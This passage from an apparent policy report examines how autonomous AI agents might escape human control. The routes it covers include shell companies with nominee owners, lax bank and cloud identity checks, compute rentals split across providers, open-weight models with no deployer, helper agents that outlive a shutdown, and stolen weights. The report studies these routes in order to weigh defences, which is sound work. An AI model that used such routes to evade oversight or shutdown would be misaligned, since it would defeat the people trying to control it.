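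The same paper compares the first round with a database of each country's rules. Countries with stricter laws tended to have more compliant firms, though the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in compliance. Firms in the United States fell unusually far short of the country's rules.

### What banks asked for

An anonymous company is of limited use without a bank account, so the researchers tested banks next. For *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real companies instead of inventing customers. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that there were 12, in places including Delaware, Britain, the British Virgin Islands, Bangladesh and Pakistan. Assistants then asked roughly 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms to open accounts for the companies.

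The banks received 15,563 emails and answered 22.7 percent. The researchers varied where the company came from, whether the email demanded secrecy or mentioned the rules, and how much money the company had handled ($500,000, $3 million or $30 million). Banks reacted little to risk, although a survey of 116 scholars had predicted a strong reaction. They refused more often when the company came from Pakistan or its owner demanded secrecy, but the amount of money made no significant difference. The summary of the final study, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), suggests that banks follow fixed routines instead of weighing each customer.

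About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the owner's, so the representative who wrote the email could apparently have sent their own passport. Nominees use this gap, because a bank can correctly verify a genuine passport that belongs to someone other than the owner.

The study recorded what banks said they would require, and some may check more before opening an account. It also predates today's AI agents. But if banks apply little extra scrutiny to an obvious terrorism risk, adding "may be run by an AI" to their list of warning signs would probably not change much.

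### Who has to name a company's owners

The United States nearly had a national register of company owners. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress enacted in January 2021, about 32 million companies had to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, who owned or controlled them (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). Reporting began in 2024. After several courts had blocked the reporting rule, the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies in March 2025 and then exempted them. The rule still applied to about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the country.

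In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) states that it will also delete the information Americans had already reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the requirement burdensome for law-abiding small businesses and said that ending it would not compromise national security. The foreign companies still covered do not have to name American owners.

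Opponents of the rule sued on 27 October. They include 21 states and the District of Columbia according to *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules* (Singh, 2026), or 20 states and the District according to *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (The Dispute Index, 2026). They argue that the executive cannot repeal a law by writing a rule. The Corporate Transparency Act is still law, and the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it that month, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. A later administration could therefore bring reporting back, but it would have to collect most of the data again.

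New York's own law will not fill the gap. It now covers only limited liability companies formed abroad, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor’s Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs* (2026). The legislature voted to separate the law from the federal definitions, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in December 2025. She said the state had meant to collect information similar to what the federal government collects, without burdening companies further.

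American banks must still identify a company's owners when it opens an account. Bisanz and colleagues warn that this duty may change too, because FinCEN has to revise it to fit the narrower reporting rule. For now, banks have no government record to check what a domestic company tells them. *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026) describes the same growing gap for financial advisers.

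European countries kept their registers but restricted who can search them. The European Union required public access from 2018 until 2022, when its Court of Justice ruled that this violated owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gave member states until July 2026 to grant access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. A business that wants to check a customer for links to money laundering can also have a legitimate interest, so a cloud company might qualify.

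Britain's register is still public, but for years nobody checked the names in it. Findley and colleagues found an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Since November 2025, Britain has been phasing in identity checks for directors and the people who control companies. The checks should remove invented names, but a nominee with a genuine passport can still pass them.

### Companies with no human members

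Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that software could control an American company that had no human owner. A founder forms a limited liability company whose operating agreement, the contract that governs it, commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder, who is the only member, then resigns. Under a widely used model law, such a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override this. If it cannot, two companies could own each other, which would give each a non-human member.

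Lynn LoPucki's 2018 article "Algorithmic Entities" built on this argument. LoPucki thinks that algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that a company gives an algorithm an identity that hides the fact that it is not human. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and they compete for registration fees.

Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer reply that courts would not read company law this way. Legislators wrote these laws for companies with members, and a judge could treat a company without any as dissolved. Registrars can also strike off companies that fail to file reports or keep a local representative. British law avoids part of the problem by requiring every company to have at least one human director. Bayern answers that American law lets founders write almost any operating agreement, and that courts usually enforce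 these agreements.

No well-known court decision has settled the matter. The closest examples are the software-governed organisations that states such as Wyoming register, and these generally have human members. Critics may be right about how a judge would rule, but someone would first have to sue, and people have little reason to sue a company that pays its bills.

For an agent trying to open a bank account, a company without members would be worse than one with a nominee. American banks must identify at least one human who controls a company, and this company would have nobody to name. It would be safer for the agent later, because there would be no nominee who could take the money or talk to the police. It would suit an agent that already had suppliers who accepted stablecoins and never asked who owned the company.

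### Borrowed and invented people

A company's listed owner may also be an invented person, or a real person who doesn't know the company exists. Many firms check identity remotely, using documents, databases and video calls.

North Korean IT workers have tested such checks on a large scale. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping them pose as Americans. According to the Department of Justice, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. KnowBe4, a security training company, hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The background check found nothing because the worker had used a real person's stolen identity. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

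These cases leave out the applicants whom employers turned away, so they don't show how often the checks fail. In a small test in 2014, the US Government Accountability Office applied online and by telephone for subsidised health insurance as 12 fictitious people, and the federal marketplace approved 11 of them. Employers and insurance marketplaces may check less carefully than banks, but all of them have trouble matching a remote applicant to genuine records.

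An agent could handle the correspondence and do the work, and AI can now generate faces and voices for video calls. The agent would still need a person wherever a firm insists on meeting in person or mails something to a home address. Chapman mainly kept employers' laptops in her house so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. Requiring a branch visit for large accounts would expose the person helping the agent, but it would also burden honest customers who live far from a branch.

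### Which remedy would help most

Making formation firms liable is the best-supported measure. Findley and colleagues found near-perfect compliance in several countries that regulate these firms, and EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* attributes compliance largely to how closely governments regulate and audit them. The United States would gain most, since its firms did so badly and many need no licence. A regulator could send firms test emails, as the experiment did, and fine those that offer a company without requiring identification. Founders who file their own paperwork would escape this check, so the registrar would have to identify them.

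A register that verified owners' identities would replace invented owners with real people, and an official could see that one person was directing 400 companies. But a nominee could still be listed in place of the real owner, and few nominees would be deterred without penalties for lending their names.

Duties on banks and large sellers of compute are also necessary, because an agent needs only one lax country to get a company and no government can regulate formation firms everywhere. A bank can refuse any company that doesn't prove who controls it, wherever the company was formed. The bank study suggests that banks could easily treat such a duty as a requirement to collect anyone's passport. Supervisors would therefore have to test whether banks ask for the passport of the person who controls the company and find out how that person controls it.

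These measures would also make shell companies more expensive, which matters mostly to small agents. Suppose the company and its nominee cost $3,000 a year. That is a 50 percent surcharge for an agent that spends $6,000 a year on servers, enough to stop it growing in the earlier calculation, but only 0.5 percent for an agent that spends $600,000.

A government that could adopt only one remedy should target the firms that form companies, because their failures are the best documented and some countries have already fixed them. But this would do little against agents unless the country's banks also refused foreign companies that had not proved who owned them. Neither step would detect a real owner who lets an agent run the company, though a court could at least find that owner.

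## Whether sellers of computing power can turn away unidentified agents

An agent with a shell company or stablecoins still has to keep paying for a computer to run on, so restricting its access to computing power may work better than restricting its access to money. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they fill buildings and draw megawatts of power. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones.

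Renting out chips also leaves the seller in control of them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a government cannot recall a chip after export or control what the buyer does with it. A cloud company already records how much compute each customer uses and can end their access at any time.

### Know-your-customer checks for compute

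Egan and Heim want the US government to make cloud companies identify customers who may be training the most powerful AI models. The check would apply above a threshold for the total number of operations a customer's rented chips perform. Egan and Heim suggest starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and reviewing the figure regularly. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the total without looking at anyone's data. Warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would give the companies time to start the check, and they would cut off a customer who reached the threshold without completing it.

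The customer would have to provide proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the name, home address and identification number of every beneficial owner. The cloud company would check these against government registries and ask what the compute was for. It would then watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, such as signs of training by a customer who had said it would only run a finished model.

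Sellers would also report some customers to the government, including companies on sanctions lists, customers who ask for far more compute than the best current models need, and customers whose funding has no clear source. The funding criterion might catch an agent that had saved cryptocurrency and could not explain where it came from.

Monitoring would reveal less. Some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing, which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data, and Egan and Heim would leave code and data private anyway, relying instead on chip-hours, the type of cluster and how its chips are connected. A seller could perhaps tell from these that a customer was running a model, but not whether a person was in charge of it.

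A footnote in the proposal describes a hypothetical AI model that behaves like a computer worm, looking for more compute so that it can copy itself. The footnote recommends making sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity, but a shell company with a nominee director meets that requirement. Egan and Heim hoped that the US register of company owners would make shell companies less of a problem, but American companies no longer have to report to it.

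### Why a training threshold misses agents

By common estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. A customer would therefore reach the threshold after

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours

The 160-chip cell in Wijk's earlier calculation, which ran a very large model, would use 1.4 million chip-hours a year. It could run continuously for four years before anyone had to check who was renting the chips. An agent on a single eight-chip server could run for almost 80 years.

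Egan and Heim's scheme covers the development of models and leaves the compute used to run them for later work, so the threshold was not designed to catch such agents. They expect most customers to be either far above the threshold or far below it, because training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars. Cloud companies would therefore have only a handful of developers to check, but nearly every agent would go unchecked.

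A much lower threshold would reach more agents, along with university groups, start-ups and hobbyists. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial firms spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. A simple check on every customer of every cloud company would cost much less, but it would also be easier for a nominee to pass.

### Splitting a cluster into small rentals

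Suppose a law required cloud companies to identify anyone renting more than 100 chips at once. An agent that wanted 160 could avoid being identified by renting 32 from each of five companies, because each company would see only its own rentals.

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their deposits to stay below the limit. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime. Egan and Heim expect customers to split their compute purchases in the same way, and suggest that cloud companies share information about their customers. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell one another. A cryptographic method called private set intersection could help, because it lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

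But the companies need names to compare. If they identify only customers with more than 100 chips, they don't know who their 32-chip customers are. Egan and Heim also mention a tiered scheme, with a light identity check for all cloud customers and a thorough one above the threshold. This would work much better for controlling agents than the threshold alone, because the companies would also have smaller customers' names to compare.

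The agent would then need a different person or company for each rental. Renting the 160 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $2.8 million a year. Five shell companies at $3,000 a year each would add $15,000, or about 0.5 percent. Splitting one large model between distant data centres would also slow it down.

### The rules in December 2026

In January 2024 the US government proposed something close to the light check. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, published a draft rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep accounts. The companies would also have to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in the training of certain large AI models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). Morrison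 Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the bureau left the technical definition of those models for later.

The identity check matters more for agents than the reports on training, because it would also apply to small accounts. It covers only foreign customers, but a seller would have to ask every customer for some information to find out who was foreign.

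The rule never took effect. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal that March. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a more recent post by a company that sells identity checks, treats the final version as still to come. American cloud companies therefore have no general duty to identify their customers.

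The US has moved faster on rules aimed at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, allows case-by-case approval of some chip sales to China that the bureau previously presumed it would refuse. The licence conditions in the Federal Register require the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. A Chinese company that imports chips under such a licence must therefore screen its remote users, but an American company renting out the same chips at home does not have to.

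Renting chips abroad remained a way around the export controls, because the bureau did not count cloud services as exports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, supports the bill but finds the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The bill was still in Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

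The Bureau of Industry and Security then took another approach, controlling the chips that go to foreign data centres. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must look into who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

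*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the licence requirement starts at 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above that limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. If the points follow the scale that American export rules normally use, on which an H100 scores about 15,800, the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A 160-chip cell would use about a fifth of that. The limit counts only compute supplied to companies from the listed countries, so compute supplied to an agent's shell company with a Belgian owner would not count.

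The rule could still help indirectly. A data centre that has to find out whether a customer has Chinese owners will learn who the owners are, and could use the same process to refuse customers who cannot name any. The bureau also warns that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or lose access to chips. If the bureau extended the rule to unidentified customers, it could put the same pressure on countries where sellers don't check who their customers are.

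| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it identify whoever rents one server for an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud identity rule | Proposed in 2024, never made final | Yes, if the account holder is foreign |
| US licence conditions for chips sold to China | In force | Only at Chinese companies that buy under such a licence |
| US remote access rule | In force since 19 November | Not as a rule; it looks for owners from certain countries |
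| Remote Access Security Act, US | Passed the House, not law | No; it would let the Commerce Department write rules |
| AI Overwatch Act and Chip Security Act, US | Due to join the annual defence bill, not law | No; they deal with Chinese access and the location of chips |
| AI Act, European Union | In force, with duties applying in stages | No; its compute threshold applies to developers |
| Real-name rules, China | In force | Yes, the person or company that opens the account |

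The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and places extra duties on its developer. It does not require cloud companies to identify the customers who rent their chips. China comes closer to a general identity check. Its Cybersecurity Law requires real names for network access and several other online services, and the large Chinese cloud companies verify customers before selling them servers in mainland China, though a verified customer can still hand the server to an agent.

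### What chip smuggling shows

Chinese companies have had good reason to look for chips that American law denies them, so their success in getting them is a rough guide to how well a ban on selling compute to agents would work. Grunewald and Fist estimated in 2025, for the think tank Center for a New American Security, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide, but even 10,000 chips would be enough for about 60 cells of 160 chips each.

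FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smugglers take computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

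In prosecuted cases, small companies often bought the chips. The US Department of Justice charged four people in November 2025 over the export of 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors said the defendants had used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that, despite its name, never took part in a property deal. A seller who checked the company's background might have questioned why it needed AI chips. In December 2025 the department announced that a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of more advanced chips.

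Smuggling raises the price of chips, though. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with Nvidia's B200 chips were selling in China for about 50 percent more than in the United States. In the earlier calculation, a 50 percent surcharge would make an agent that earned $1.30 from each dollar of compute shrink by about 13 percent a month, even if nobody seized its chips. A ban can therefore keep agents from growing even if it fails to stop much of the smuggling. But Chinese buyers pay that premium because ordinary sellers must turn them away, and an agent with a company and a bank card can still buy from those sellers at the ordinary price.

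### Small cloud companies

An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, which wants to know that the customer can pay. Customers can often rent a single server through a website. A commenter on the 2024 exchange between Wijk and Ngo reported renting three servers, each with eight H100s, in the previous week without an identity check.

This is one person's anecdote, and the commenter did not name the companies or say how they were paid. If they were paid by card, a bank had already checked the cardholder. Adapting the shell company experiment to cloud companies would be much more informative. Researchers could approach several hundred of them as ordinary customers, as customers paying in stablecoins and as openly unsponsored agents, and record what each company asked for.

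A law alone would not change these companies' habits. Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Egan and Heim write that reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. They also suggest rewarding employees who report violations, which could work well at a small cloud company where a few people see every large account.

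Nvidia may have more influence over neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips, than most governments do. It now requires them to list their customers and those customers' needs before it allocates any chips, according to Faisal, who cites The Information. If Nvidia also required neoclouds to identify every customer, the rule would apply even in countries where the law doesn't require it. However, Nvidia has little commercial reason to care about an agent that pays for one server. Its influence would also weaken if chips became plentiful, and it has no such influence over sellers of second-hand chips.

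### How much of the world's compute an agent could reach

Ownership of large data centres is concentrated enough for regulators to know most of the owners. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, most owned by leading American technology companies. Only a minority of these contained AI chips in 2023. Inspectors could visit all of them, but a 160-chip cell would draw only 200 kilowatts, 2 percent of the capacity of a 10-megawatt data centre.

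Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. Suppose the owners of 99 percent of that computing power refused every unidentified customer, which would be far better compliance than the formation firms managed. The other 1 percent would still equal 150,000 H100s, enough for more than 900 cells of 160 chips.

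An agent would have to compete with other customers for those chips, but it would not run short for a long time. At $2 per chip-hour, 150,000 H100s would cost about $220 million a month. An agent that began by renting $100,000 of compute a month and grew by 12 percent a month, as it could under the weaker controls in the earlier calculation, would need more than five years to spend that much. Prices would probably rise before then, because sellers who knew the agent could not rent elsewhere could charge it more.

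Concentration is therefore a weak defence against a small agent but a much stronger one against an agent that wants as much compute as a leading developer, because it would be very hard to assemble a million chips from sellers who don't check their customers' identities. This supports Wijk's view that people could limit the scale of such agents even if they could not shut all of them down. It also means the companies with the most chips should be the first to check identities, even though most small agents could rent elsewhere.

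### Location checks in the chips

Some chips are outside regulators' view because nobody tracked them after the first sale. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone had diverted them. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for this and related bills. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Faisal reports that congressional leaders had already agreed to attach the measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

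One method of locating a chip measures how long it takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre and has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Dorsey writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. It is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

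The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said in an interview that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The dispute has mattered less since 30 November, when Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

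The bill leaves several gaps. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March text lets the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of signals. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move the chips first. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. It covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, not those that stay in the United States. The bill also would not require chips to shut down in the wrong place. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause ruling out any requirement for a kill switch.

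A location check also doesn't identify who is using a chip. An agent could rent a server in an approved data centre, and its chips would pass the check because they were where their owner had said. Location checks would be more useful for finding the sellers. A regulator that knew which buildings held the chips could send test customers to the companies renting them out, including small ones it hadn't known about.

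## Agents run on open-weight models

Chan and colleagues' ID scheme relies on a deployer that assigns each agent's ID, keeps logs and can shut the agent down when websites complain. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on it without a deployer. Nothing in the weights requires an ID, and the company that trained the model usually doesn't know who is using it.

### No deployer to complain to

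Chan and colleagues list this "decentralized" operation among the limitations of IDs. They worry mainly that if websites began to require IDs, honest users who run their own agents would be locked out or have to switch to a deployer. Their remedy is the automated ID service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which would work with the software people use to run agents.

Before Let's Encrypt issues a certificate for a web address, it checks that the applicant controls that address. An agent has no equivalent of a web address. A similar service for agents could confirm that an agent holds a certain secret key, but not which model it runs on, how many copies share the key or who started it. Websites could then recognise a returning agent, but they still wouldn't know whom to contact about it. Even if the service also checked the user's identity, it could only revoke the ID, because whoever controls the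 server would keep the logs and the ability to shut the agent down.

An agent with no deployer may still have an owner, but there are no deployer's records to help find that person. In Arbel and colleagues' example of an FBI investigation into a home network, the open-weight agents had been gone for months by the time anyone asked about them.

A scammer could also run agents privately to avoid giving a telephone company their IDs, unless the company refused to connect calls without an ID. Such a rule moves the check from the deployer to the business the agent deals with, where most of the useful controls on open-weight agents have to be.

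### Refusing agents and recognising them

A business that checks credentials can refuse an agent without them, whether the agent runs on a closed model or an open-weight one. A bank can ask for a passport, a cloud company can identify whoever rents its servers, and a shop can accept only agents with a signed permission, all without knowing which model the customer uses.

Recognising an agent that poses as a person is much harder. Chan and colleagues suggested CAPTCHAs, the familiar website puzzles, as a stopgap, but warned that AI might learn to imitate the mouse movements that newer versions check. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich used an ordinary image-recognition model to solve every image puzzle they tried in a widely used version of Google's CAPTCHA. Agents have since become far better at operating a browser, so a puzzle alone is now a very weak barrier.

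Websites can also check a visitor's network address, device and account history. This works better against a thousand new accounts on one server than against an agent that uses its owner's browser. It is hard to know how many agents get through, because websites count the ones they miss as people.

Even a good detector can flag more people than agents if few customers are agents. Suppose a cloud company gets 10,000 new customers a month, of whom 50 are undeclared agents, and its detector catches 90 percent of agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of people. It would flag 45 agents and about 100 people. If the company turned them all away, it would lose about 100 honest customers and still let in five agents. Asking everyone flagged for proof of identity would be better, though an agent with a human helper could provide it.

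A seller that identifies every customer doesn't need a tool to detect agents, but its human customers lose some privacy. Proof-of-personhood systems, which let someone prove that they are a unique human without giving a name, would reduce that loss, but a person could still lend the proof to an agent.

### What it costs to run a leading open model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it should run on the same hardware as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

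A simple formula gives the memory needed to hold a model:

memory ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

K3 uses 4 bits, or half a byte, for most parameters, so the formula gives 1.4 terabytes. The published file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron. The 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which accounts for about 0.09 terabytes of the difference. The machine needs more memory for the text the agent is working on.

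The easiest way to run K3 is on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory and fit in one server. The cloud company Lambda used 16 chips in two servers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but a setup that large makes more sense for a company with many customers than for a single agent.

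Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives median prices for November 2026. The table applies them to a month of 730 hours.

| Hardware | Price per chip-hour | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s, on demand | $9.32 | $54,000 |
| 8 B300s, reserved in advance | $5.02 | $29,000 |
| 24 H100s, on demand | $3.92 | $69,000 |
| 1 RTX 5090 gaming card, for a much smaller model | $0.72 | $530 |

The H100 price is almost twice the $2 used in earlier examples, though Sarı lists one seller with a median of $1.79. An agent might also have to wait for a B300 server, because only 10 percent of B300 listings were confirmed as available in early November.

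An agent that earns $2,000 a month from small programming jobs cannot afford the largest open models at these costs. But the hardware has become easier to hide. The cell in Wijk's calculation needed 160 chips and about 200 kilowatts to run a 10-terabyte model. K3.1 Pro needs only eight B300s, and a server with that many draws roughly 14 kilowatts, which would attract much less attention in an office building.

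An agent can also buy an open model's output from a provider instead of renting a whole server. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens. For $54,000 a month, an agent could buy 5.4 billion tokens, or about 2,100 per second. Buying output would be cheaper than renting the server unless the agent needed far more text than most agents do.

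A provider that hosts an open-weight model can do much of a deployer's job by checking who pays, keeping logs and closing accounts. But an agent that loses its account with one provider can buy access to the same model from another. Ifeng's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), a Chinese article on the release of the model K3, names five companies that quickly began to offer it, including Together AI and Fireworks AI. By contrast, if OpenAI or Anthropic cuts off an agent that runs on a closed model, the agent may have to switch to a different model and might do its work less well.

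An agent running on a smaller model doesn't need the provider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes a 2025 result that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models of any given time within a year. If that still holds, an agent on one gaming card could be about as capable as the best models of late 2025. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of roughly 50 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Renting one costs about $500 a month, like the server in earlier examples, and someone who already owns one can use it without a seller's permission.

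### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its index of general ability. The difference in scores was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

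*How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about four to six months behind closed models on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, even by accident, but not on private ones, so the public tests may understate the gap.

Open models are further behind in cyber skills, which an agent could use to take over other people's computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. AISI's earlier tests had shown a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber skills than the strongest closed American models. In October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

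A model that trails by a few months can still do a lot of paid work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that carry out tasks by typing commands, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, against 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, also describes a project in which the model built a simulator of human walking and improved it over 167 assignments, until a figure that had collapsed within seconds could walk for 11.2 seconds. In July the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Kimi K3 above Claude Opus 4.8 and below Claude Fable 5 on a range of office tasks.

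Open-weight agents can also do work that only dishonest clients would pay for. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

An agent in hiding would therefore compete with lawful agents that run on models a few months ahead of its own. This may not reduce its income much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete, but finds both good enough for tasks that take less than eight hours. Most small freelance jobs are shorter than that.

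### Published weights and stolen weights

An agent that runs on a closed model would have to steal the model's weights before it could run outside the developer's control. It would need to get past the developer's security and send out perhaps several terabytes of data. At one gigabit per second, a file the size of K3's weights would take about three and a half hours to transfer, and a developer that limits or monitors outgoing data could notice in that time. Afterwards, the developer would know what it had lost and have a strong reason to look for it, and anyone found running the weights would have to explain how they got them.

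An agent that runs on published weights can download them again without breaching security and usually without breaking the law. Its server looks like thousands of others that run the same model for ordinary customers. Investigators would have to detect the agent by what it did, because possession of the weights would not prove wrongdoing.

Better security at AI companies helps prevent the theft of model weights, but controlling published weights takes a separate measure, such as limits on publication, which does nothing about theft. Agents run on stolen or published weights still need computing power, so checks by sellers of compute apply to both. A stolen model would probably be more dangerous, because it could be months ahead of anything the public can download.

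An agent on a closed model could also rent a server and start helpers there on an open model. If the developer then shut down the original agent, the helpers would keep running. Tests of self-replication should distinguish this from an agent stealing its own weights, since an agent that can download and run a public model may not be able to do that.

### Whether to restrict releases

Some people would stop developers from publishing the most dangerous models. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Users can remove a published model's safeguards, and nobody can recall its weights. According to Ifeng, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has never called for a general ban and that ordinary open models have public value, but he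 wants safety tests for all strong models, open or closed.

A restriction would have to cover several countries. Moonshot is Chinese, Amazon is American, and Mistral is French. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral published the model in October. Mozilla writes that the US government debated a ban this summer and decided against it. People could also keep using models they had already downloaded, so a ban could only limit how much better open-weight agents become.

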